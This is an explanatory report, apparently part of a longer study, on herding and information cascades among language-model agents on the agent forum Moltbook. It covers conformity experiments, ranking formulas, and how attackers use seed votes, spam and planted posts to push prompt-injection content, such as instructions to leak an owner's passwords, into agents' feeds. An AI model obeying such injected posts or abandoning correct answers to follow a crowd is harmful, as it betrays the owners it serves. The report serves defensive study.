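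Seeing other voters' reasons as well as their votes helps, but only full disclosure solves the problem completely. If every voter could see all the earlier signals, the evidence would keep growing and the crowd would eventually settle on the right answer. In practice, people tend to share one or two reasons of their own and leave out most of what they have heard from others. The survey therefore considers a case in which each person also sees the previous person's signal. Wrong cascades still form, and some last forever, because the extra signal is much like having a more accurate signal of one's own, which a long enough run of matching choices can still outweigh. A comment thread under a post would help most if voters wrote down what they had noticed before reading anyone else's opinion.

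### The theory in the laboratory

The economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published the best-known test of the model in 1997. Six people took turns guessing which of two urns the experimenter was using. One urn held two balls of one kind and one of another, and the other held the reverse. Each person privately saw one ball, which matched the majority in the urn being used two thirds of the time, then announced a guess aloud. Correct guesses earned money. In 56 rounds with these urns, earlier guesses leaned far enough to one side for a cascade to be possible, and cascades formed in 41 of them (73%).

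Anderson and Holt took this as strong support for the theory. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, questioned whether people were following the crowd for the reasons the theory gives. In their own experiment, the simple rule "follow your own signal" explained the choices much better than a correct weighing of the odds.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because someone whose ball agrees with the crowd makes the same guess under either rule. A run of matching guesses may therefore contain few real tests of the theory. The informative cases are those where a person's ball points against a clear lead. If people often stick with their own evidence in those cases, human cascades should be rarer and break more easily than the model predicts.

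That stubbornness benefits everyone who chooses later. Suppose the second voter in the worked example, and any later voter in the same position, always followed its own signal when the evidence was balanced. The first two votes would then reveal both voters' signals, and the long-run share of wrong cascades would fall from about 25% to 15.5%. It is doubtful that language models are stubborn enough to provide this benefit. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) found that, in discussions of logic puzzles, groups of models followed majorities more often than human groups did.

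### How an agent platform differs from the model

The model assumes that voters make independent mistakes, but two agents that run the same language model may misread a post in the same way.

Tak and colleagues provide some evidence on this. They gave groups of three agents a version of the Wason task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. The agents ran on four small open models; some groups used a single model and others used a mixture. Each agent gave a private answer before any discussion. In 1,242 of 5,700 groups (22%), all three agents began with the same wrong answer. The same happened in 22 of 424 human groups (5%).

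Human groups were more likely than agent groups to begin with no correct answer, so the puzzle was not simply harder for the models. Among groups that began with no correct answer, all members shared one wrong answer in 45% of the agent groups and 7% of the human groups. These counts combine single-model and mixed groups, so they don't show how much of the overlap comes from using the same model. The puzzle is also known for leading people to particular mistakes. Agents on Moltbook have different character files and memories, which may make their errors more varied.

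Shared errors make a wrong outcome somewhat more likely. In the extreme case, every agent receives the same signal, and the whole crowd is wrong 30% of the time instead of 25%. This is not strictly a cascade, because each agent is following its own evidence. That also makes the error harder to correct than a cascade. Hiding earlier votes doesn't help, because no agent has a contrary signal to reveal, and adding more agents provides no new information.

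The danger is greater when a post's author is hostile. The theoretical model fixes *p* above one half, but an attacker can reword a post until a particular language model misjudges it, and other agents running that language model will tend to misjudge it too. For such a post, *p* may be far below one half, and additional honest votes make the result worse.

Voting on a forum is also optional, so an agent that dislikes a post can move on without leaving a trace instead of voting it down. Guarino, Harmgart and Huck (2011), in *Aggregate information cascades*, studied the extreme case, in which choosers see only how many others have taken one of the two actions and don't know their own place in the queue. They found that cascades can then arise only on the visible action. On a forum that showed only the total of upvotes, this would mean that only upvote cascades could arise.

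Suppose that every reader who saw zero upvotes stayed silent, regardless of its signal. The first reader also sees zero and can't tell that it is first, so it would stay silent too, and no post, good or bad, would ever get a vote. Zero upvotes would then be no evidence against a post, so a reader with a favourable signal should vote for it after all. According to the 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, an upvote cascade is certain with enough choosers, whatever the quality of the item, so in theory every bad post would eventually get one.

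*Social learning with partial and aggregate information* (Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants chose in turn whether to invest, seeing only how many earlier participants had done so. Upvote-style cascades formed less often than the theory predicts. Some participants also declined to invest despite favourable signals, which the theory rules out.

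Moltbook is a less extreme case because it has downvotes. A post's age is another clue, since many readers have probably passed over an old post with few votes. According to the survey, cascades in both directions become possible again once choosers know roughly where they are in the queue. Still, if most agents that dislike a post stay silent, bad posts will get upvote cascades more often than in the original model, and a run of early downvotes will be less likely to sink a good post.

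Finally, agents see vote totals, while voters in the model see the whole sequence. This difference alone doesn't make wrong cascades more likely because, as Bikhchandani and colleagues pointed out in 1992, a voter in their model can learn as much from the number of upvotes minus downvotes as from the full sequence. But totals do hide seed votes. An agent that could see the order might distrust a burst of upvotes in a post's first minute, but it can't distinguish those votes from others in a total.

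Totals also make it easy to mistake copied votes for independent ones. In the worked example, ten upvotes in a row justify odds of only 3.05 to 1, because all but the first two are copies. An agent that treated them as ten separate judgements would calculate odds of about 4,800 to 1. It would then dismiss the weak public evidence that should have broken the cascade, and become more confident as the total grew. This error makes wrong cascades last longer, even if they start no more often. Populations of AI agents may be prone to it. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) found that models shown running totals tended to follow them, and that their cascades corrected themselves less readily than human ones.

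## Whether language models follow the crowd

Two experiments on people serve as benchmarks for herding, which is any shift in choices towards what others have chosen. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published the first, called Music Lab, in 2006. They ran nine copies, or "worlds", of an online music market, each offering the same 48 songs by unknown bands. Visitors to eight worlds could see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Visitors to the ninth saw no counts.

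Every world began with the same songs and no downloads, so large differences between them had to come from visitors influencing one another. When people saw the counts, downloads became more unequal and it was harder to predict which songs would become popular. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which also listed the songs in order of downloads. A song's own appeal still mattered. Hashemi and colleagues later calculated that songs' shares of downloads in the worlds with counts correlated with their shares in the world without them at 0.74 in the first experiment and 0.56 in the second.

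In the other experiment, published in 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave a single artificial upvote to randomly chosen new comments on a live social news site. The upvote made the next reader 32% more likely to upvote the comment and raised its final score by about 25% on average. Artificial downvotes had no such lasting effect, because later readers corrected them. Since the researchers chose the comments at random, comment quality can't explain the difference.

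People in both experiments could still listen or read for themselves. The results therefore show herding, but they do not show that anyone ignored their own evidence entirely, as voters do in the cascade model.

### Music Lab with language models

Hashemi and colleagues repeated Music Lab in 2026 with 168,480 agents running on 13 language models. They generated 48 new songs so that neither the songs nor their reputations could have appeared in the models' training data. The agents received titles and lyrics but no audio. Each agent had a short persona with an age, gender, country and two favourite genres.

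An agent first saw all 48 titles and picked exactly four. It then read the lyrics of those four and answered yes or no to whether it would recommend each one. Every yes raised that song's count by one before the next agent's turn. Each model went through three conditions:

- **No counts:** 1,440 agents in one world, each seeing the titles in a random order.
- **Counts only:** eight separate worlds of 720 agents, who saw how many recommendations each song had, again in a random order.
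- **Counts and ranking:** eight more worlds of 720 agents, who saw the counts with the most recommended songs at the top.

The world without counts shows what a model's agents like when they choose alone. The main measure of herding, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the other worlds with it:

*D* = Σ *p*(*i*) × log[*p*(*i*)/*q*(*i*)]

*p*(*i*) is song *i*'s share of all recommendations in a world with counts, and *q*(*i*) is its share in the world without them. The sum runs over all 48 songs. *D* is zero when the two sets of shares match and grows as they diverge. The researchers first added half a recommendation to every song's total, because the formula doesn't work with a share of zero.

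If agents choosing alone spread their recommendations evenly over all 48 songs, and agents who saw counts spread theirs evenly over only 15, *D* would be log(48/15), or 1.16 with natural logarithms. The 13 models' average was slightly higher, at 1.19, in the condition with counts and ranking.

### How far the models herded

All 13 models diverged from their own independent choices, both when they saw counts alone and when they also saw a ranking. On average, they diverged about nine times as far as people did with counts alone and about four times as far with the ranking added. The models varied widely. With the ranking, GPT-5 came close to the human level, while the small open model Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far as GPT-5 or people did. Models that reason at length before answering diverged much less than the others. The others diverged 2.4 times as far as the reasoning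 models with counts alone and 3.2 times as far with the ranking.

The ninefold gap may partly reflect the formula, which gives a lot of weight to songs that almost nobody chose independently. A song whose share rises from 1% to 5% adds about 0.08 to the sum, but one that rises from 0.01% to 5% adds about 0.31. The models probably had more songs that started near zero, because their independent choices were much more concentrated than people's. Without counts, the models averaged 0.446 on the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when all songs have equal shares, while people scored 0.187.

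Another measure, unpredictability, avoids this problem. It is the average difference in a song's share between two worlds that started out the same. The reasoning models were only modestly more unpredictable than people, and three of them (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) were slightly less so in the ranked condition. The other models were still more than twice as unpredictable as people. The finding that many models herd more than people still holds, but how much more depends on the measure.

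The researchers also asked whether a song's later success depended more on its own appeal or on the first few agents to choose. The table gives two correlations for some populations in the ranked condition. One is between a song's share in the worlds with counts and its share when members of the same population chose alone. The other is between its share among the first 30 to choose in a world and its share among those who chose later.

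| Population | Correlation with independent choices | Correlation with first 30 choosers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.557 | 0.723 |
| GPT-5 | 0.815 | 0.889 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.779 | 0.858 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.425 | 0.976 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.177 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.118 | 0.998 |

With Gemma 3 4B, the first 30 agents in effect settled the result for the other 690. A high figure in the last column could also come from agents having the same tastes, so the gap between the columns is better evidence of herding. That gap is small for GPT-5 and very large for the Gemma models. When there was no ranking, people's downloads followed the songs' own appeal (0.740) far more closely than the choices of the first 30 people (0.316). For 12 of the 13 models, the agents' downloads followed the first 30 agents more closely than the songs' appeal, even without a ranking.

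### Whether the crowd corrects itself

A crowd that starts badly may recover if enough later choosers trust their own judgement. Hashemi and colleagues tested for this by splitting the recommendations in each world into an earlier and a later half, then checking whether the later half came closer to the order of songs in the world without counts.

Human crowds moved back towards independent choices in 15 of 16 worlds. The correlation with those choices rose from 0.633 in the earlier half to 0.773 in the later half with counts alone, and from 0.575 to 0.660 with ranking. The models did not reliably recover. Some of their worlds moved back towards independent choices, others moved further away, and the average change in the ranked condition was close to zero.

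This is worrying in models such as Gemma 3 4B, which ended up far from their own preferences and stayed there. It matters less in GPT-5, which had not moved far and so had less to correct. The worlds also stopped at 720 agents, and the researchers note that recovery might take more agents than that.

More capable models herded less. Hashemi and colleagues compared each model's divergence with its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, science and general problem-solving. The rank correlation was −0.85 in the ranked condition (−1 would mean that divergence always fell as scores rose). With counts alone it was −0.55, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Most of the high scorers were also reasoning models, so it is unclear whether reasoning or general ability made the difference.

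The researchers expect herding on simple tasks like this one to decline as models improve. They add that harder tasks, conversation between agents or rewards for agreeing could increase it, but their experiment included none of these. The task also had no right answer, so models that abandoned their own preferences to follow the crowd did not make a mistake in cascade theory's sense.

The paper treats the comparison with people as only a rough guide. Music Lab's visitors heard songs, decided how many to sample and downloaded the ones they wanted, while the agents read lyrics, had to pick four and made recommendations. A firm comparison would need people to do the same task as the agents. Each population of agents also ran on a single model, whereas Moltbook's agents run on many.

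Having to pick songs by title may also make agents herd more than they would on Moltbook. Agents can tell little about a song from its title, so the count is one of the few clues they have when deciding what to read. When agents could pick 12 songs instead of four, average divergence in the ranked condition fell from 1.19 to 0.75. A Moltbook agent that fetches 15 posts sees all of them before it votes, so it has less reason to rely on the counts.

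### Position or popularity

When a site ranks posts by votes, the most popular posts appear at the top. An agent that always picks from the top of the list will seem to follow the crowd, even if it ignores the vote counts.

Hashemi and colleagues checked whether a title's position affected the models' choices, using the conditions where each agent saw the titles in a different random order. With or without counts beside the titles, most models picked about equally from all 48 positions. The exceptions were Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini, which modestly preferred titles near the top. People in Music Lab preferred the top much more strongly, perhaps because few had the patience to consider all 48 songs.

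*Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Prandi's team with nearly the opposite result. Agents browsed a simulated feed modelled on Moltbook, again with 48 items, and decided which to endorse. The software reshuffled the feed at every visit. Depending on the condition, it hid earlier endorsements, let them build up naturally, or showed ones the researchers had set in advance.

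Agents chose almost entirely from the first few positions in the feed. Among those items, one with any endorsements did better than one with none, but additional endorsements gave no further advantage. Items low in the feed got almost no endorsements, even when they displayed a high endorsement count.

The experiments differ in ways that could account for the conflict over position:

- **Task.** Hashemi and colleagues told agents to choose four songs from a list of short titles, which invites a model to compare the whole list. An agent browsing a feed and endorsing what it likes can stop after a few items. If the feed also contained longer texts, the later ones may have had less influence on the model's answer.
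- **Model.** The two models that preferred the top in the song experiment were among the weakest tested. Prandi's team may have used similar ones, but *Agentic Microphysics* does not name the models or give the number of agents, and the full manuscript is unpublished.
- **Design.** Each agent in the song experiment had a persona with favourite genres, which gave it a reason to search the whole list for titles to its taste. *Agentic Microphysics* mentions no personas, and an agent without tastes of its own has less reason to look past the first few items.

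The conflict over the size of the count is harder to explain. Most models in Hashemi's study kept following the early leaders through 720 agents, even when the order was random. If they had distinguished only between zero and some recommendations, the counts would have stopped favouring particular songs once most songs had at least one. The two studies may differ because Prandi's agents judged each item on its own, so counts of 5 and 500 both meant that others liked it. Hashemi's agents had to choose between songs, and the relative size of the counts is useful for that.

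Hashemi and colleagues suggest listing the songs from least to most popular, which would help separate the influence of list position from that of popularity counts. Agents that prefer the top of the list would then pick unpopular songs, and agents that follow the counts would pick from the bottom.

The answer matters for Moltbook because it determines how early votes affect a post. If Prandi's team is right, early votes help a post mainly by moving it up the feed, and hiding the vote count would change little. The song experiment suggests that a displayed count has its own effect, at least when agents must choose among many items. Prandi's task is more like browsing Moltbook, but Hashemi's experiment is much better documented, so neither is clearly the stronger evidence about Moltbook.

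### Larger models and more capable models

In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue that scale makes cascades stronger, which seems to contradict the song experiment. They had four agents decide in turn whether to approve invented loan applications. The agents played a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate, and each saw the decisions, confidence and written reasons of those before it. The researchers ran the same 5,760 applications with the roles in different orders.

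Agents using a model with three billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) agreed about 90% of the time, and later agents corrected about 20% of earlier errors. With models of 70 billion parameters or more, agents agreed more than 99.9% of the time, and later agents corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors. Bajaj and colleagues conclude that later agents repeat the first decision.

High agreement alone doesn't establish that language models follow the crowd. Four copies of a good model might reach the same decision without seeing each other's work, and the paper gives no agreement rate for agents deciding independently. The near absence of corrections is stronger evidence, though it could also occur if all four agents would have made the same error on their own.

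Another of the paper's results conflicts with the claim that order matters more as models grow. Changing the order of the roles moved the small model's approval rate between 36.4% and 95.4%, a spread of 59 percentage points. For the two large models, the spread was about 21 points, which is still large for a loan decision. If the larger models were copying the first agent more faithfully, the choice of who goes first should matter more, unless the four roles also differed less to begin with.

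In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) measured more directly how strongly a model follows a majority. They simulated groups of 50 agents, each supporting one of two opinions, such as "cats" or "dogs", or "renewable energy" or "fossil fuels". At each step they picked an agent at random, showed it a list of the others' opinions, and asked which it wanted to support. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions.

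One formula fitted nearly all the results. Let *m* be the group's balance of opinion, from −1 if everyone supports B to +1 if everyone supports A. The chance that an agent chooses A is then

*P* = ½{1 + tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)]}

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to +1. The number *h* is the model's own leaning, positive if it favours A, and *β* is how sharply the model responds to the balance of opinion.

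With *β* = 2 and *h* = 0.1, for example, an agent chooses A about 60% of the time when the group is evenly split, but only about 6% of the time when 90% of the group supports B. A group that starts near 90% support for B will settle above 96%, although every member would lean towards A in an evenly split group. A group can get stuck like this only if *β* is above 1 and the leaning *h* is weak enough. At *β* = 2, *h* must be below about 0.27.

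By this calculation, groups could get stuck on the opinion they would not otherwise favour in more than 60% of the pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. The researchers then started groups with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side, and the formula correctly separated most of the groups that stayed there from those that recovered. Groups could also get stuck after temporary pressure. In one run, the researchers added 35 agents that never changed their opinion to a group of 50. The group switched opinion and did not switch back after the researchers removed the added agents.

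The prompt contained no arguments or facts about the topic, and the agents ran with reasoning off or at its minimum. The percentages therefore describe what models do when they have only a leaning and a list of other people's choices, whereas an agent reading a post also has the content of the post.

De Marzo and colleagues found that larger models tended to have a higher *β* than smaller ones in the same family, though the effect was strong only for Qwen 2.5. The Gemma results in the song experiment partly fit this pattern. The 27-billion-parameter version retained less of its own preferences than the 12-billion one, but the smallest version retained the least.

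The findings may conflict less than they seem to, because a larger model isn't necessarily a more capable one. Bajaj and colleagues compared older models that don't reason before they answer, and De Marzo and colleagues mostly switched reasoning off. Without reasoning, a bigger model may just be better at picking up what the others chose. Most of the models that best resisted the crowd in the song experiment do reason before they answer.

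The tasks also differed in what agents saw from others. Loan agents read their predecessors' arguments, which larger models probably write more persuasively, while song agents saw only a number. Nobody seems to have run one model with and without reasoning on both tasks, which would show how much each difference matters.

### Going along with a wrong answer

Questions about songs and opinions have no correct answer, so following others may be reasonable. A stricter test is whether a model will deny something it can plainly see. The psychologist Solomon Asch ran this test on people in the 1950s by asking them to compare the lengths of lines after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) puts the rate at which people went along at about 32%, or about 5.5% when a single ally broke the actors' unanimity.

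Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, adapted Asch's method for models that can read images. According to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, the models got 100% of the answers right on three visual tasks when they worked alone. They began to give wrong answers when the prompt included a group's wrong answer. They conformed more when the prompt described the group as scientists or judges than when it described them as children or chatbots.

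That last result is mildly reassuring for a site whose members are all AI agents, since the same wrong answer had less influence when it came from chatbots. But a Moltbook account can describe itself as anything, and agents may treat high karma as a sign of authority.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou found in October 2026 that leading models still conform to a majority view (*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*). They asked a model the same question many times, with and without a made-up consensus, and compared the two distributions of answers. This can reveal a shift that a single answer would miss, such as a model going from nearly certain to undecided.

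*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that a unanimous wrong group made models abandon right answers much more often than a unanimous right group made them fix wrong ones. Models changed their answers more as more peers committed to the same answer, though each additional peer had less effect than the last. Labelling some peers as authorities also drew models towards those peers' answer, about equally whether it was right or wrong.

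In their review of earlier work, Hashemi and colleagues describe a 2026 study of 23 models by Zafar Hussain and Kristoffer Nielbo. Most methods of reducing conformity to wrong peers also made the models less likely to learn from right ones. Letting models reason helped them resist wrong peers and learn from right ones on questions they could work out for themselves, but the trade-off remained on harder questions and on questions of pure recall. A post about an unfamiliar event is more like a question of recall, so reasoning may help agents less there.

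### Likes and persuasion in a simulated feed

A social network shows an agent many posts at once and lets it ignore most of them. *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (Peng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) simulated a day on a site like Weibo, the Chinese microblogging service, with 558 agents running on a small model, Qwen-8B. Each agent saw about 7 to 33 posts at a time, with running totals of likes and reshares, and could read, like, repost or quote them.

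Agents read without responding in 73% to 98% of cases, depending on the condition. They were much more likely to respond to popular posts. In the baseline condition, the odds of a response were about 102 times higher for each one-unit rise in the logarithm of a post's earlier engagement.

Unlike Muchnik's team, Peng and colleagues did not assign the counts at random, so their very large figure does not measure herding. A post that agents found interesting would collect likes early and keep collecting them even if nobody could see the totals, and the analysis can't separate that from copying. The result shows only that popularity and engagement are correlated among agents.

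The researchers did control what the prompt said about normal behaviour, so those results are firmer. Without any such statement, fewer than 0.2% of actions were reposts. When the prompt described reposting as what agents typically do, the share rose to between 1.6% and 5.5%, even though every other option remained open. Moltbook's instruction file could have a similar influence on all its readers at once, and reposting carries a text to new readers.

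Agents can also influence each other through what they write. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) covers 4,400 simulated discussions on networks of 18 to 42 agents. The simulations used four models from OpenAI and Google and 55 policy statements. In each discussion, one or two agents were told to persuade the rest. After each of ten rounds, the researchers measured the remaining agents' positions on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), using the probabilities the model gave to seven possible answers.

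When two persuaders argued opposite sides, agents that saw more of one persuader's posts moved further towards its position. Over a whole discussion, seeing the typical number of posts was associated with a shift of 0.16 to 0.26 towards the side in favour and 0.22 to 0.32 towards the side against. Posts from ordinary agents passing on the opposing argument were associated with a much smaller further shift of 0.015 to 0.053, though those agents had not been told to persuade anyone.

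With a single persuader, opinion generally drifted toward the persuader's position, but the number of its posts an agent had seen barely predicted the agent's next move. The network determined both an agent's starting opinion and which posts it saw, so these associations may not be effects of the posts.

Only 0.18% of the agents' messages openly reversed a position, far fewer than the measured shifts in opinion would suggest. Someone monitoring a forum's posts could therefore miss such a shift until the agents voted or acted on it.

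### From following votes to following orders

In all these experiments, agents chose songs, stated opinions, answered questions or reacted to posts. None had to decide whether to follow an instruction that a stranger had put in a post, and no published study appears to have tested whether a high vote count makes an agent more likely to follow one.

The closest evidence comes from *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, which found that authority labels pull models towards an answer whether or not it is right. If upvotes work like authority labels, each agent that reads a popular post might be more likely to obey it. But the finding may not carry over to injected instructions, because developers specifically train models to refuse orders that arrive inside a web page, whereas changing an answer on a test has no downside for a model. Zenity's field campaign on Moltbook doesn't settle the question,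 because its posts had both seed votes and a persuasive story, and the firm did not compare the same post with high and low vote counts.

Any effect probably depends on the request. Hashemi and colleagues cite 2025 work by Xiaochen Zhu and others, who found that models conform more when they are unsure of their own answer. An agent might well be unsure whether a link is worth opening, and a few hundred upvotes could tip the decision, but it should be much more certain that it shouldn't send its owner's passwords to a stranger.

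Votes move an instruction's post up the feed, so more agents read it even if the vote count itself doesn't influence them. If readership doubles, twice as many agents obey. If the vote count also raises the share of readers who obey from 2% to 3%, three times as many do. To separate the effect of readership from that of the vote count, researchers would have to show agents the same harmless request in the same position, assign the vote count at random, and record how many carry out the request.

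## How ranking turns votes into readers

Votes bring a post readers only if the platform uses them to order the feed. Some agents respond strongly to that order. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) simulated a site like X, where each agent saw 40 posts at a time over 20 rounds. With two news posts at random positions in the feed, an agent gave news an estimated total of 0.227 likes, comments, reposts and follows per round. With the same two posts in first and third place, the total was 1.618, about seven times as many. Showing four news posts instead of two raised the total from 0.227 to only 0.363.

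All 13,835 agents ran on GPT-4o mini, one of the two models that preferred titles near the top in the song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues. Other models may respond less to position.

### The hot formula

Reddit's "hot" rule combines votes with posting time. According to Zenity Labs, Moltbook's public code refers to a rule of the same type. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, write it as

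*score* = sign(*v*) × log₁₀(max(|*v*|, 1)) + (*t* − *t*₀)/*D*

The post with the highest score comes first. The terms work as follows:

- *v* is the post's net votes, meaning upvotes minus downvotes.
- The logarithm gives one point for each tenfold increase in votes, so 10 votes earn one point, 100 earn two and 1,000 earn three. A post with one net vote or none earns nothing.
- The sign makes the vote points negative if downvotes outnumber upvotes.
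- *t* is the posting time in seconds, and *t*₀ is a fixed date in 2005 that makes no difference to the order.
- *D* sets how many seconds of posting time are worth one point.

A post's score doesn't fall as the post ages. Newer posts overtake it because they start with a higher *t*.

Reddit's usual value for *D* is 45,000 seconds, so a post with ten times as many votes as another ranks level with it when it is 12.5 hours older. Roytburg and Ippolito used 800 seconds to suit a short simulation. The documentation that Moltbook published with its code lists four ways to sort posts (hot, new, top and rising) but gives no value for *D*. The calculations below use Reddit's value, though Moltbook's may differ.

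Agents on Moltbook hardly ever downvote. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 19,340 downvotes and 3,156,630 upvotes on posts from the site's first 40 days, so only about 0.6% of votes were downvotes. They put the usual share on Reddit at 10–20%. Downvotes therefore do little to lower a bad post's rank on Moltbook, and it sinks only when newer posts pass it.

### What fourteen seed votes buy

Suppose an attacker publishes a post and immediately gives it 14 upvotes from other accounts. The logarithm of 14 is 1.15, so the votes add 1.15 points to the post's score, the same as publishing it 14.3 hours later. The post will rank above anything published in the next 14.3 hours that has no more than one net vote.

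In the data from Zerhoudi and colleagues, 53.9% of posts had no upvotes. At the recent rate of about 10,000 posts a day, agents publish roughly 6,000 posts in 14.3 hours, and the attacker's post would start ahead of more than half of them.

The same 14 votes help a post much less when it is already popular. Zenity's post had 35 upvotes, and the firm's own 14 raised its score under the hot formula from 1.32 to 1.54, the same gain as being posted 2.8 hours later. This assumes the other 21 votes would have arrived anyway, but some agents may have voted only because they saw earlier votes.

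Because of the logarithm, a few fake votes are very effective, but each additional vote adds less. The first ten votes count for as much as the next 90, and an attacker who goes from 100 votes to 1,000 gains only another 12.5 hours.

Evidence from human users suggests that early votes can have large effects on a live site. In *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015), researchers cast early votes on randomly chosen Reddit posts. Posts that received an upvote were 7.9% more likely than untreated ones to reach a final score of 1,000, and 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000. Early downvotes made no difference to the chance of reaching such high scores. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of a better position from that of a higher displayed score.

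### The feed that stopped moving

Moltbook's hot feed did not behave as the formula predicts. Zenity found that some posts stayed near the top for more than 17 days. With *D* at 45,000, a 17-day-old post is 32.6 points behind a new one, so it would need more than 10³² times as many votes as the new post to stay ahead. The most upvoted post in the site's first 40 days had 7,858 votes, which should have given it about two days above new posts with no votes.

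Zenity concluded that the live site either used different code or had a fault in its ranking. It estimated that a new post needed about 1,100 upvotes to enter the top ten. This may be because the site in effect sorted posts by votes alone, with age making little or no difference. Outsiders could check this using the dataset that Zerhoudi and colleagues released, which includes votes and Moltbook's own hot score for many posts.

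According to Zenity, a new post would have to collect its 1,100 votes in under a minute, before newer posts buried it. That probably overstates the difficulty, because agents can also find a post through its community's page. And if the ranking ignores a post's age, old votes count as much as new ones, so an attacker with enough accounts could add votes over several weeks.

The stuck posts had between 43,000 and 113,000 comments each. Zenity attributes these numbers to agents fetching the same posts at every check-in and commenting again. Votes didn't build up the same way because a second upvote from the same agent cancels its first, so an agent that doesn't remember its last visit can remove its own vote by accident.

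A stuck feed makes it harder for a new attacker to reach readers, because fourteen seed votes leave a post far below a threshold of 1,100. But it also keeps posts that are already at the top visible. Under the hot formula, a harmful post with 1,100 votes would fall behind new posts with no votes after 38 hours. In a stuck feed, agents would keep reading it until someone removed it, and an agent that ignored the post's instruction once would have to ignore it again at the next visit.

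There is also little sign that posts reached the top on merit. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that a post's length, a crude measure of quality, had almost no correlation with its upvotes (0.06), while its number of comments had a moderate one (0.32). They suspect a loop in which upvotes improve a post's position, which brings comments and further upvotes. The correlation between comments and upvotes can't establish this, because a good post would also attract both.

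### What each feed exposes agents to

Moltbook's instruction file gave agents commands to fetch three lists of posts: the newest on the whole site, the hot ones, and a personal feed from the communities and accounts they follow. These lists expose agents to an attacker in different ways.

The list of newest posts ignores votes, so every post is briefly visible to any agent that checks the list. At 10,000 posts a day, the 15 newest cover just over two minutes, and an agent that checks every half hour has about a 7% chance of seeing a particular post there. On the busiest day in February, with 148,897 posts, the 15 newest covered less than nine seconds and the chance was about 0.5%. These figures assume that agents post evenly through the day.

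An author can increase that chance only by posting more often, which rewards spam. When Zenity studied the site, the general community was receiving cryptocurrency spam every few seconds.

The personal feed did little to protect agents with default settings from this flood. Moltbook automatically subscribed new agents to its largest communities, including the general one. These had more than 100,000 subscribers each, while most others had between a handful and about 1,300. A default agent's personal feed, also sorted by newest, was therefore nearly identical to the site-wide list. Joining smaller communities didn't help much, because the general community's posts still far outnumbered theirs.

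The hot feed shows the same few posts to every agent that requests it. An attacker who gets a post into this list reaches far more agents than one whose post appears briefly among the newest. Moltbook had both problems that the simulation in *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (2026) predicts: newest-first ranking lets new messages displace old ones whatever their quality, and popularity ranking lets early favourites keep new messages out.

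Nearly all activity on an ordinary post happens early, and most posts get little after the first few hours. De Marzo and colleagues found that the rate of new comments falls roughly in inverse proportion to a post's age, so a ten-hour-old post receives them at about a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. The pattern was similar for posts from each month between February and August 2026. Seed votes are therefore most useful in the first minutes, when few genuine votes have arrived and most of a post's readers have yet to see it.

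### When an agent's own likes shape its feed

Many other sites choose posts for each member by estimating what that member will like. Agents use some of these sites too, for instance to manage an owner's account on X. In *The Like Trap*, Xing, He and Li (2026) studied whether planted posts could gradually take over such an agent's feed. They used a formula from OASIS, an open simulator of social media.

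The simulator converts each post and the user's profile into a list of numbers called an embedding, in such a way that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. It then measures how closely two lists match, with 1 meaning a perfect match. The score of post *p* for user *u* is

*s*(*u*, *p*) = sim(*u*, *p*) × [1 + *w* × average sim(*p*, *q*)]

Here sim is the similarity between two embeddings, and the average runs over the posts *q* that the user liked most recently, normally the last five. The weight *w* is normally 1.

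Suppose an ordinary post has a similarity of 0.80 to an agent's profile and 0.64 to its recent likes. It scores 0.80 × 1.64, or 1.31. A planted post has a similarity of only 0.70 to the profile but 0.95 to the recent likes. It scores 0.70 × 1.95, or 1.37, so it ranks higher. If the agent likes the planted post, that post joins its recent likes and raises the scores of similar posts, including ones that the profile alone would have kept out.

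With *w* at 1, likes can at most double a post's score. According to the paper's theory, if ordinary posts need a profile similarity of 0.80 to reach the feed, a planted post with a similarity below about 0.59 can't reach it, whatever the agent has liked.

Xing and colleagues tested this with 50 user profiles, about 2,000 ordinary posts and 200 planted posts. The planted posts ranged from close to poor matches for the profile. In each of 400 rounds, the software randomly picked ten of the 100 highest-scoring posts and showed them to the agent, which could like as many as it wanted. The attacker added all the planted posts at the start and did nothing afterwards.

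The planted posts entered the feed in order of how closely they matched the profile, starting with the closest. The most distant group took an average of 179 to 247 rounds, depending on the model, to fill at least half of the feed. Between 48 and 68 of the 200 planted posts became candidates for the feed even though they matched the profile too weakly to qualify on that basis alone. The agents liked 32 to 57 of those.

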